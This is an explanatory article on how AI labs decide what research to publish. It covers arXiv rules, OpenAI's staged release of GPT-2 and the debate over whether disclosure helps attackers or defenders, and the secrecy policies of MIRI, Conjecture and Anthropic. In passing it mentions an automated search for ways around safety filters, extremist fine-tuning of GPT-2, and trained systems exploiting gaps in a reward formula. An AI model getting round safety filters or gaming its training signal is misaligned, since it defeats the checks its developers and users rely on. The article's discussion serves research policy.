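# Rules for publishing AI capability research and safety research, and why some labs withhold findings

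## What AI researchers publish, where, and who decides

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers produce papers, computer code, data and trained models, and for most of the field's recent history they released much of this freely. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom judged the leading developers highly but not maximally open. Staff at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly posted their latest papers online and presented them at conferences, and the companies gave away some of their software. The largest developers have since become more secretive about how they build their models, partly for public safety and partly for profit. Outsiders often cannot tell which reason decided a given case.

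### Channels and gatekeepers

AI researchers usually publish a new result first as a preprint, a paper put online before or without peer review (checking by other specialists). Most AI preprints go to arXiv, a free repository of nearly 3 million manuscripts. Volunteer moderators with advanced degrees in the subject look at submissions before they go public. They can refuse a paper or move it to another category, but they do not peer-review it. The listed grounds for refusal, which are not exhaustive, include poor scholarship, lack of originality, plagiarism and offensive images, but not the danger of a true result. A careful paper on a harmful technique would therefore break none of the listed rules. Once arXiv has announced a paper, it considers a request for removal only if the submitter had no legal right to post it.

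arXiv did tighten its rules in 2026, for a reason that has little to do with dangerous knowledge. AI writing tools have made papers cheap to produce. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported 40,363 submissions in September 2026, against 20,569 in September 2024 and 9,869 in September 2016. An author may now submit only two new papers a month. Newcomers need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field, according to Library Learning Space (2026), where an institutional email address used to be enough. Authors who leave invented references or stray chatbot text in a paper face a one-year ban; ETV Bharat (2026) describes a procedure in which a moderator flags the paper, a section chair confirms the evidence and the author may appeal. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research-integrity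 experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could police it at scale. In computer science, arXiv also takes review articles and position papers (papers that argue for a view) only after a journal or conference has accepted them, which probably slows arguments about AI risk more than it slows new training methods.

Peer-reviewed conferences carry more prestige than preprints. Other researchers score each paper, and the organisers choose among them. Journals work similarly but more slowly, with an editor in charge. A rejection hurts the authors' careers, but if they have already posted a preprint, the work stays public. The culture of these venues has favoured disclosure. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) pointed to top conferences that had begun to demand code and data, and to the backlash among researchers when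 the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* chose closed access.

A company can publish blog posts, system cards, code and model weights without approval from anyone outside it. A system card is a developer's own report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and it is published without peer review. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour. A model has open weights if anyone may download and run them, and the developer cannot recall the copies afterwards.

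For researchers in industry, the employer has the most control over publication and can stop a release through any of these channels. Google stated in 2019 that it does not make research available "without first reviewing the potential risks for abuse", and that it weighs the scale of benefit against harm, the uniqueness of the work and the options for mitigation. Employers also have a selfish reason to allow publication. Researchers, especially the most talented young ones, want to show peers and future employers what they can do, so a company that forbids publication has a harder time hiring them. Bostrom noted that this motive is independent of any wish to advance science. A company may therefore stop allowing publication when secrecy becomes worth more to it than the recruits.

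Regulators seldom read AI papers before publication. They can use secrecy and export-control laws to forbid a disclosure, or disclosure laws to require one.

### What a release can contain

A single piece of research holds several things that a developer can disclose or keep back separately.

| Disclosure | What an outsider gains |
|---|---|
| That a result exists | Knowledge that the goal is reachable, and so a reason to try |
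| The score | A claim about how good the result is, hard to check alone |
| The method | A route to the same result, given enough data and computing power |
| The training data | Material for a copy, and a way to look for errors or private information |
| The training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training) | An estimate of the cost, and of who else could afford it |
| The code | Saved labour, and the details that the paper leaves out |
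| The weights | The working model itself, to run, study or alter |

A company can disclose some parts of its research without disclosing others. For example, it can publish a model's weights but keep its training data secret, or describe a method without saying how much computing it took.

Whittlestone and Ovadya treat publication as a choice about content, timing and distribution. Their companion paper, *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), lists options for the last two. On timing, a laboratory can publish at once, on a date that leaves time for countermeasures, or after some outside event, such as another group's replication of the work. It can also hold the work back and review that decision every two months, or release successively stronger versions in stages, with time between them to look for harm. On distribution, it can publish to everyone,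 decide requests case by case, give access to people who have passed an audit, or share only with an informal circle of trusted groups. A team with a voice-cloning system might publish the paper immediately, give the code to vetted researchers and hold back the finished program until telephone networks had defences against it.

"Open or closed" therefore describes the choice poorly, and it already described ordinary practice poorly in 2019. Few laboratories always published a system others could run, and many papers lacked the detail needed to replicate the work easily, often for practical or commercial reasons.

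Ovadya and Whittlestone base their case for partial release on how research leads to harm. A malicious actor has to learn of a capability, find the skill and tools to deploy it, and then benefit enough to continue. Withholding code or a finished product makes the second step harder even when the idea is public. Their example is Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions on video in real time. Its developers did not share their code, and three years later nobody had built an easy-to-use product on it. One case cannot show that withholding the code was the reason, and Ovadya and Whittlestone also mention the competition for engineers who could have built such a product. They acknowledge that restraint can fail altogether. Two papers that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, progress may come in steps too small for anyone to decide where to stop publishing,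 and a group that refuses to hold back (a "defector") may gain an advantage over those that do.

### Capability research and safety research

Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Safety research aims to reduce the harm AI systems may do, and includes measuring dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. One paper can be both, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably prevents some accidents and also makes the model a better product. A test that detects a dangerous ability also gives other developers a score to raise. Researchers have tried to measure how far the two kinds of work overlap.

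Safety and capability research are defined by their purpose, so under a rule such as "publish safety work, withhold capability work", someone must still judge a paper's effects. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques was unambiguously good, but only if it did not lead to too much openness about other AI work.

### Reasons to withhold

Developers can most easily defend withholding findings in public by citing the risk of misuse. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) introduced the usual term for this concern, defining an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or just an idea, such as using fission in a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. News that somebody has succeeded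 can also be hazardous. Drawing attention to public knowledge can make it more dangerous, because an adversary otherwise has to search through countless ways of doing harm to find the effective ones. Ovadya and Whittlestone add the hazard of a finished product that people with almost no skill can use. The remedies can conflict. Silence about voice cloning avoids giving fraudsters the idea, but telephone companies may not make caller numbers harder to fake until the public is worried.

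Publication may also speed up a race. Bostrom argued in the 2017 paper that if every developer has the same algorithms, only data and computing power still separate them, so more of them are close to the lead. If the safeguards for a very advanced system took six months of extra work after everything else was finished, or made the system run a hundred times slower, a developer with a long lead could accept that. One with close rivals would give up the lead, perhaps to someone less careful, and the more close rivals there are, the more likely it is that one of them skips the safeguards. High computing costs weaken this argument somewhat by limiting the number of competitors, though the few developers who can afford those costs are the ones in the race.

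Labs also withhold findings to protect their commercial advantage. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge master's dissertation, Kembery (2024) noted that a model with ten times the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 large language model, might cost billions of dollars. Giving away its architecture, weights and training data would be "financial suicide", or at least a huge help to competitors. Kembery also cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months on average, with a range of 5.3 to 13 months. At the average rate, a rival that learned a year's worth of improvements at once could match a model with well under half the computing. Companies therefore guard algorithmic insights, meaning knowledge of methods that improve a model, as distinct from the weights. "Financial suicide" is too strong as a general rule, however, because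 firms can profit from ideas they give away. Bostrom listed several ways this can happen. For instance, imitators need time to catch up, and free software can create demand for the firm's paid services.

Rivals can obtain findings that were never published. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* describes firms that reverse-engineer a competitor's products or hire away its employees, and states whose spies obtain the blueprints of a new weapon, so that its inventors end up fighting their own invention. A lab that fears this will restrict what its own staff can see and avoid publishing details that tell a thief what to look for or how to use what he has taken. But an adversary who notices the secrecy may infer that the information is valuable and try harder to get it.

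### Reasons to publish

Other people can check a published claim, but to repeat an experiment they need the method, and often the code and data. If only a score is published, readers have to take it on trust. Bostrom suspected that outside scrutiny matters more for safety than for performance. Developers get plenty of objective feedback on whether a system works but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety.

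Sharing research freely also lets researchers build on each other's work instead of solving the same problem repeatedly. Algorithms are what economists call non-rival goods, meaning one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Universities and small companies that could not have paid for the original work benefit too, whatever the developer's motives.

Publication can also help defence, because people who protect networks or detect forgeries can prepare only for what they know about. Computer security uses a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw keeps it from the public until those responsible have had a chance to fix it. This works best when a fix is possible and someone has the job of making it. Researchers still dispute whether disclosure in AI research helps attackers or defenders more.

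The argument from public accountability starts from distrust of the people who keep secrets. Bostrom catalogued the hazards of information, but he also observed that restrictions on it have often served special interests. He drew on an essay by Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, and that openness in peacetime makes a country militarily stronger. In AI, secrecy could also concentrate control of the technology itself, a fear that Krakovna (2016) called justified in *Clopen AI*. Whittlestone and Ovadya saw a more immediate danger, that labs would use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. They proposed that established processes and institutions govern such decisions, which leaves open who should run and pay for them.

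### Short-term and long-term effects

*Information Hazards* ends without choosing between a more selective attitude to knowledge and a firm commitment to free inquiry. Bostrom remarked that perhaps the strongest argument for the firm commitment is itself an information hazard: norms of truthfulness are fragile, and convenient exceptions could weaken them.

The 2017 paper's answer depends on the time horizon. In the short term, Bostrom argued, opening up existing research spreads current techniques at little cost, but the gain is small because so much was already public. Over the medium term, long enough for new research to reach the market, a general rule of openness could discourage investment because firms would earn less from their discoveries. A single laboratory's decision to be more open carries less of that risk and probably speeds progress. He expected faster progress to do more good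 than harm over this period.

For the long term, he considered two problems raised by systems that match or exceed human intelligence. The control problem is how to make such systems do what their designers intend, and the political problem is how to ensure that whoever holds them uses them for the common good. Openness makes control harder by making the race to develop AI closer, but it also helps by letting outsiders work on safety. It makes a monopoly by a small group less likely, but it also leaves more independent powers that must coordinate. He thought this second effect was large enough that openness seemed to worsen the political problem on balance, for anyone whose main aim is to avoid existential catastrophe. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might decide differently, because almost 1 per cent of them die each year and faster progress could help more of them before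 they die. He called all these conclusions tentative.

He favoured openness about safety methods and about a project's values, goals and governance. He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects, since it lets governments and the public prepare but may also spur rivals on. He argued that a laboratory could publish its science and code while very advanced AI was still far off and close later, because whatever it published early would have spread by the critical stage anyway. That argument weakens as the technology gets closer. Even while such AI is far off, a developer that keeps the right to close cannot offer its present openness as a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and the hope of such sharing was one of the main reasons for wanting openness.

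## GPT-2's staged release and whether publication helps attackers or defenders

### Two forecasts from 2018

A year after Bostrom's paper on openness, Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues asked AI developers to think about misuse before publishing. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper, because software would do work that had needed skilled people, and to make some new attacks possible, such as impersonating a person with a synthetic voice. They listed ideas to explore and did not ask laboratories to stop publishing. The first idea was to assess a paper's risks before publication in areas of special concern. Another was central access licensing, in which a provider keeps control of a system and lets others use it under conditions. They also recommended that AI researchers import best practices, where they applied, from fields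 with more experience of research that can serve both good and harmful ends, such as computer security.

OpenAI made a more specific forecast about itself the same year in its Charter, a statement of its principles. It wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing" and make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. The clause sets no threshold and gives nobody outside the company a say, so OpenAI could apply it case by case. OpenAI cited the clause in February 2019 when it announced the language model GPT-2, and by 2023 it disclosed almost nothing about how it had built GPT-4.

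### The release, February to November 2019

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening passage, it could continue for a page or more, which was new at the time. But even on subjects that appeared often in its training data, such as Brexit, only about half its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

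OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* and said in the same post that it would not release the full model. The company feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It published the method and the scores in a technical paper but withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of every version except the smallest. Over the next nine months it released four sizes, measured by their number of parameters (weights).

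| Month in 2019 | Model released | What else OpenAI released or shared |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The technical paper, and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; the two larger models, for selected partners only |
| August | 774 million | A technical report, and a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

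Older accounts give the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million, because OpenAI miscounted at first and corrected the figures later.

OpenAI acknowledged in February that some researchers could already reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the plan an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to revisit it in six months.

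Before releasing the 355-million-parameter model in May, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size and how much human help this required. It also looked for signs of misuse, consulted outside experts, weighed the demand for beneficial uses, and estimated how soon others would train and publish something similar. It concluded that the 355-million-parameter model carried more risk than the smallest model but much less than the full one, and that many groups could already train a comparable model.

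By August, two of OpenAI's partners, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University, had tested whether people found GPT-2's news articles credible. In one group 72 per cent did, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had first picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure reflects the work of a person and the model together. OpenAI said results like this made it more cautious about releasing language models in general, and it released the 774-million-parameter model at the same time as the results.

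In November Cornell supplied credibility scores by model size. On a ten-point scale, readers gave the 355-million-parameter model 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small last increase as a reason to release the full model, since it would add little to what people already had. The reasoning is sound for that decision but has a weakness as a general method. If a developer compares each model only with the one before it, small increases can add up to a large one without any single increase looking dangerous.

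Detection went less well. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but in August the company had estimated that a detector in real use would need to be right 99.9 to 99.99 per cent of the time. On a platform with a million genuine posts, a detector that wrongly flags 5 per cent of them would flag 50,000, while one that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent would flag 1,000. OpenAI concluded that detectors needed help from human judgment and from metadata, meaning information about where a text came from. It published the detector anyway, knowing that adversaries could use it to practise evasion.

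Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism tested whether GPT-2 could be deliberately misused. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of chosen texts) for four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each position. This showed that an extremist group could produce propaganda this way, but did not show that any group had done so.

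OpenAI found no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no cases of it, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The finding is weak evidence about the full model, which the public did not yet have while OpenAI was monitoring for misuse. It also doesn't show that staging the release prevented any harm. Perhaps few people wanted to misuse a model that needed several attempts to write a good page, and OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as such models became more coherent.

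### How long the withholding lasted

Outsiders soon trained their own versions of GPT-2. In June 2019 a student, Connor Leahy, described in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* how he had trained a full-size model. He had access to Google's specialised chips and used trial and error to solve several problems that their documentation did not cover. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the model OpenAI was still holding back.

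Most of these groups did not publish their models. Leahy kept his private because, as he explained in *Addendum*, even an imperfect copy might save someone a good deal of computing in building a better one. The company Hugging Face declined to release the large GPT-2 model, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator. When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model in August, nobody had yet published a full-size model.

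Before November 2019, Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2, made at Brown University, in *OpenGPT-2*. Gokaslan and Cohen, who were master's students, wanted to show that a malicious actor could do the same, and that holding back the weights therefore achieved nothing. *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in AVID's database of AI vulnerabilities, draws nearly the same conclusion but adds that the malicious actor would need enough skill and computing power. Many would have lacked one or the other in 2019.

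The first known outside copy of GPT-2 took about four months, and the first public one took between six and nine. The public copy came later because people who already had the model chose not to release it. A malicious group would not have shown that restraint, although it would have had no reason to give the weights to everyone else. OpenAI had made copying easier by publishing the method.

Staging can fail much faster if somebody leaks the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered in 2022 as a hosted service, planning to release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days. Research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

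### Shevlane and Dafoe's model

OpenAI called its plan "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where the practice is also called coordinated disclosure. Its critics also borrowed from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published its code and data, but at first shared the weights of its larger versions only with researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, who led the work, argued that attackers could easily build their own models and that defenders had to study the attack. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay by arguing that such models were not dangerous. Later, when his own team published a model in full, he accepted that they were dangerous and argued that this was a reason to publish.

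In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), the Oxford researchers Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether arguments borrowed from computer security fit AI research. They treated publication as a transfer of knowledge both to people who want to cause a harm and to people who want to prevent it. Dafoe was also an author of the 2018 report that recommended importing practices from computer security, and he had commented on a draft of OpenAI's February announcement.

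Publication adds little for attackers who could discover the finding themselves or get it from other attackers. Others can use the finding only if they come across the paper, understand it, and have the money, equipment and skills to apply it. Research meant for defence can also help attackers, for example when the design of a detector shows them what to avoid.

Publication therefore mostly helps attackers who are capable enough to use the research but not capable enough to do without it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers fall in this range depends on what the researchers release. An original scientific idea matters most to skilled groups that would not have thought of it. Code matters more to less skilled groups, because experts could write it themselves from the paper. Weights matter to anyone who cannot afford to train the model.

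They leave out the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every laboratory reasoned this way, all of them would publish, so they want researchers to ask what rule the whole field should follow. OpenAI did consider the likelihood that others would publish when it released the 355-million-parameter model. This reasoning has some merit, because a single laboratory cannot set the rule for a field, and if others really are about to publish, withholding its work delays defenders and gains very little.

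How much publication helps defenders also depends first on what they would have known without the paper. News of a weakness is valuable if a system has many hidden ones, but a warning adds nothing if the misuse is obvious. The benefit then depends on how many people will start work on a remedy, whether a good remedy exists, and whether anyone can put it into use at a reasonable cost. The last two factors matter most in their comparison of software with AI.

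When someone finds a flaw in a web browser, attackers may well find it too, since software has a constant supply of flaws and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. The company that makes the browser may not know about the flaw, so a report is very useful to it. Its programmers can often remove the flaw completely within weeks by writing a patch, a small change to the code, and most users get the patch automatically. If the finder gives the company a head start before publishing, attackers will have little they can use for long.

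The balance between attackers and defenders is different for synthetic text. A state propaganda agency may employ people who could build their own GPT-2, but a small group of fraudsters probably does not. Published weights would put such a group in the Goldilocks zone, able to misuse the model but not to build it. Defenders gain less from the warning because the main misuse is easy to guess. Much of the defensive work often falls to large platforms such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and would probably have seen the threat without help. The underlying weakness is also one that a software update can't fix, because people tend to believe fluent writing.

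Some researchers proposed warning the public. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that readers who learn to doubt everything will also doubt what is true. They also cite criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone. The victim had relied on recognising a voice, a habit that is nearly always useful, and giving it up would have drawbacks.

Automatic detection is the most likely substitute for a patch, but attackers can use a detector to improve their attacks. When Grover's developers ran its articles through their own detector and kept only those that passed, the remaining articles were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them. A phone company trying to catch fake voices might have to listen to its customers' calls, pay for a lot of computing and tolerate false alarms. OpenAI found similar difficulties in detecting GPT-2's text.

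### Why the norms of computer security may not carry over

Security researchers prefer disclosure because software flaws can be patched easily, but that preference causes problems in fields where fixes are harder. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system by hand, in buildings all over the world, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe think each side was following the habits of its own trade. Their most extreme comparison is uranium enrichment, where publishing a centrifuge blueprint would help a country build a bomb but wouldn't help its neighbour build a better shelter.

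They place AI research somewhere between such cases and software flaws. AI systems do things that people normally do, such as speaking, writing or playing poker, so their misuse often exploits social habits, which are harder to change than code. They argue tentatively that publication will help misuse more than defence in a significant fraction of cases, and more often in AI than in computer security. Gokaslan had compared OpenAI's delay of several months unfavourably with the month or so that is common for software flaws. On this view, a time limit borrowed from software makes little sense for AI, because that month gives a company time to write a patch.

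Shevlane and Dafoe's model covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out accidents and the other benefits of publication, including scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories. They therefore say that research could be worth publishing even when it helps attackers more than defenders. They did not measure any of the model's factors, so someone who thought detection was about to improve could accept the model and still want GPT-2 published at once.

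Cohen held roughly that position. He told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were among the best tools for detecting text that such models produce. OpenAI's experiments partly support him, since detectors trained on the output of larger models were more accurate and robust.

But defenders did not need the weights for all of that work. In May OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples for each combination of model size and settings it tested, including the sizes it was withholding. Researchers could use these samples to train a detector without giving fraudsters a way to generate new text. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend a similar approach, release with a "defensive bias", in which researchers put extra effort into defensive tools and share them more freely. The samples were not enough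 for all detection research, because fine-tuning made GPT-2's text harder to detect and outsiders could not fine-tune the sizes OpenAI was withholding. OpenAI dealt with this by giving the full model to partners, including a group at the University of Texas at Austin that studied this problem.

### The charge of publicity-seeking

Some critics said OpenAI had withheld the model to attract press coverage, not for safety. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the site of the teaching group fast.ai, reported this charge the day after the announcement. The announcement did work as advertising. It said the samples were of "unprecedented quality", and its section on the release strategy ended with an invitation to apply for jobs.

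OpenAI said it was withholding the model partly to get the field to discuss publication norms, which is hard to do without attracting attention. Coverage of the announcement is therefore poor evidence of its motive. Its later actions are somewhat better evidence. It returned to the subject on schedule, published unfavorable findings about its detectors, and completed the release in November even though larger models already existed, explaining that it wanted to give others a full example of a staged release. None of this rules out that OpenAI also wanted publicity.

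Some people outside OpenAI also defended the decision. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that researchers had to consider how their releases could be misused. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, called the staged release "a useful experiment" that had shown how many details a publication decision has to get right. OpenAI belonged to the Partnership, which brings together technology companies, academics and civil society groups.

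OpenAI controlled the evaluation of its own model, since it chose the partners who tested GPT-2 and could have stopped working with them. Partners in that position may hesitate to report bad results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, suggested that a neutral board decide who gets early access during a staged release, so that auditors would not fear losing access if they shared unflattering results.

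### What researchers thought, and the 2021 recommendations

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers conducted between the last two GPT-2 releases. The survey went to 3,030 people who had had papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 of them (17 per cent) answered at least part of it.

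In the survey, 59 per cent of respondents agreed (20 per cent strongly and 39 per cent somewhat) that research institutions should practise "pre-publication review" of work with some chance of adverse impact. The survey defined such review as a strong norm or policy of holding informed and serious discussions about the ethics of publishing. Support was higher among those who knew more about AI safety or wanted the field to give it more priority.

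In another question, each respondent saw three of seven parts of a research project and said how openly researchers should share them. Eighty-four per cent said that researchers must always share a high-level description of the method, but only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model. On average, respondents wanted to encourage the sharing of code, data and models but not require it. So OpenAI broke no rule that most of these researchers held when it first published GPT-2's method and withheld the full weights.

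The 59 per cent figure measures support for discussing a paper's consequences, not for secrecy, and a laboratory could hold that discussion and still publish every paper. The question also did not specify a reviewer or include a veto. The low response rate adds some doubt, because people interested in ethics may have been more willing to answer. Zhang and colleagues found that respondents had less-cited work than those who ignored the email and were more likely to work at universities, although academics and industry researchers gave similar answers on publication norms.

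By the summer of 2019, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI had started working together on publication norms, to draw up questions for scientists to ask before they publish. In 2021 the Partnership issued six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. It asked individual researchers to disclose more about the possible consequences of their work in their papers, and to make such discussion normal. It asked heads of research to review those consequences earlier in a project, when changing course is easier, and to commend staff who pointed out bad ones. It asked conferences and journals to consider possible consequences in peer review and to set up a separate process for judging risky papers. The recommendations were not binding, and each laboratory still decided whether to withhold its own findings.

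## Safety research kept private for fear of speeding up AI

OpenAI delayed GPT-2 because people might misuse it. Some safety researchers have instead withheld work because learning how to control AI may also show others how to build it faster. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They fear it will arrive before anyone knows how to align it, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Three organisations have written rules or statements about this.

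### MIRI's nondisclosed-by-default rule

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, turned to the alignment problem around 2003. In November 2018, its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) that most of its research would become "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety. Soares did not say who would make that decision, and he warned that delays could be very long. MIRI could also show a result to selected groups instead of the public. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the rule the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about dangerous AI research.

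MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks by adjusting their weights in small steps to reduce error. It wanted a method whose results people could understand from the start. Soares could not tell whether this work was safe to publish, and he used two comparisons to explain why. MIRI's ideas might turn out to be like interval arithmetic, which calculates with an upper and a lower bound in place of a single number, so the user knows how large the error can be. Interval arithmetic makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI should spread ideas like that widely. Its ideas might also turn out to be like probability theory, which cannot recognise objects in photographs by itself, but which the people who built machine learning relied on. Ideas of that kind could help capability research years later, in ways nobody could foresee.

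Soares also thought privacy would help the researchers think. Staff reported that they held back from ideas that might be dangerous to share, and that they thought more freely in closed rooms and at retreats. Under the new rule, they could explore an idea first and decide later whether to publish it. Soares expected substantial drawbacks: MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get scientific feedback, outside researchers would progress more slowly, and keeping secrets would take effort. He still predicted that MIRI's own research would speed up on balance.

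MIRI reported "steady progress" on the research programme in December 2019, but a year later, in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Secrecy may not have contributed, since most research this ambitious fails. But outsiders could not check either the 2019 report or Soares's later assessment. The effect on fundraising was manageable, as MIRI had raised about $6.4 million in 2020 by the time it published the update. MIRI still kept most of its other research private by default, but it published some, including a new mathematical framework for describing agents.

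MIRI then put policy and public communication ahead of research. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, set out the aim of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It did not mention the nondisclosure rule. By October 2026 MIRI was campaigning publicly on the danger of extinction, so the rule now matters much less to its work.

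### Conjecture's infohazard policy

Conjecture, a London AI company, wrote far more detailed rules. Its chief executive was Connor Leahy, who as a student had copied GPT-2 and kept the copy private. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) uses "infohazard" more narrowly than Bostrom did, for information that would bring AGI sooner. The policy covers code and techniques for training networks faster. It even covers the fact that Conjecture was using, or wanted to use, a published technique for this purpose, because revealing this could draw attention to the technique.

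Every project was classed as secret, private or public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project, and only members of listed groups could know about a private one. Leahy, as "infohazard coordinator", had access to everything and agreed on each new project's status with its leader. Any project that might conceivably advance capabilities started as secret. Staff could also ask for secrecy, and Leahy had to give reasons if he refused.

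Conjecture's policy made it hard to release results. A secret project could become private only if the coordinator and all its members agreed. To make it public, every member had to agree again, so one reluctant member could block publication indefinitely. A strong majority of trusted outsiders also had to approve. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the policy, and the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were among its examples.

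The company defended these small circles with a calculation. If each of 30 employees independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 stay silent is about 21 per cent (0.95³⁰). At 99 per cent each, it is still only 74 per cent. The company would fire anyone the coordinator judged to have leaked on purpose.

The policy sets out precise procedures but gives little help in judging whether a finding is risky to share, since almost any useful finding about neural networks could "conceivably" advance capabilities. Conjecture promised quarterly reviews and better guidelines after some months of trial, but little is public about how the rules worked in practice. The closest to an insider's assessment comes from Beren (2023), who had worked at Conjecture. He wrote in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* that experience had turned him against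 such rules except in exceptional cases, though he did not name the company.

### Anthropic's unpublished capability research

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, separates capability research from two kinds of safety research. "Alignment capabilities" means developing methods for training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science" means testing whether those methods work and understanding what models have learned. The company said it generally did not publish its capability research because it did not want to speed up AI progress.

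Anthropic itself decides which category a project belongs to. It described no reviewer, appeal or procedure for exceptions, though its use of the word "generally" allows them. In practice, the company would publish a borderline method by classifying it as alignment work.

Anthropic was similarly cautious about demonstrations. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began to deploy it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A reader on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, still thought that the race between Anthropic and OpenAI was speeding up the whole field. The policy cannot fully prevent this, because a company that keeps its methods secret can still spur rivals by releasing a strong product.

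Anthropic still had the 2023 statement on its website in the summer of 2026, when it was selling some of the most capable models available. It has become more open about safety goals and test results. It publishes safety targets in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to make its departments coordinate and partly in the hope that other developers will publish theirs. In 2026 it reported that it kept Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave, public and up to date, and that it published alignment results for every model it assessed. It has also released figures on how much of its AI research Claude does.

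Even in safety research, a lab may publish a result before its method. The same progress report describes an automated search for ways around the filters that block dangerous requests. The system beat the best human attempt on 23 of 24 combinations of question and filter, and tied on the other. It took one or two days, while people had taken weeks or months. Anthropic promised a fuller account later.

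### Learning from human feedback

Sorting research by purpose works badly when one method serves two purposes, and the standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and the first model trains to score well on that prediction.

Reinforcement learning from human preferences began as safety research. Developers cannot write a formula for most of what people want, and a system trained on a poor formula tends to exploit its gaps. Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that people's comparisons of a system's behaviour could replace the formula in some cases. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define.

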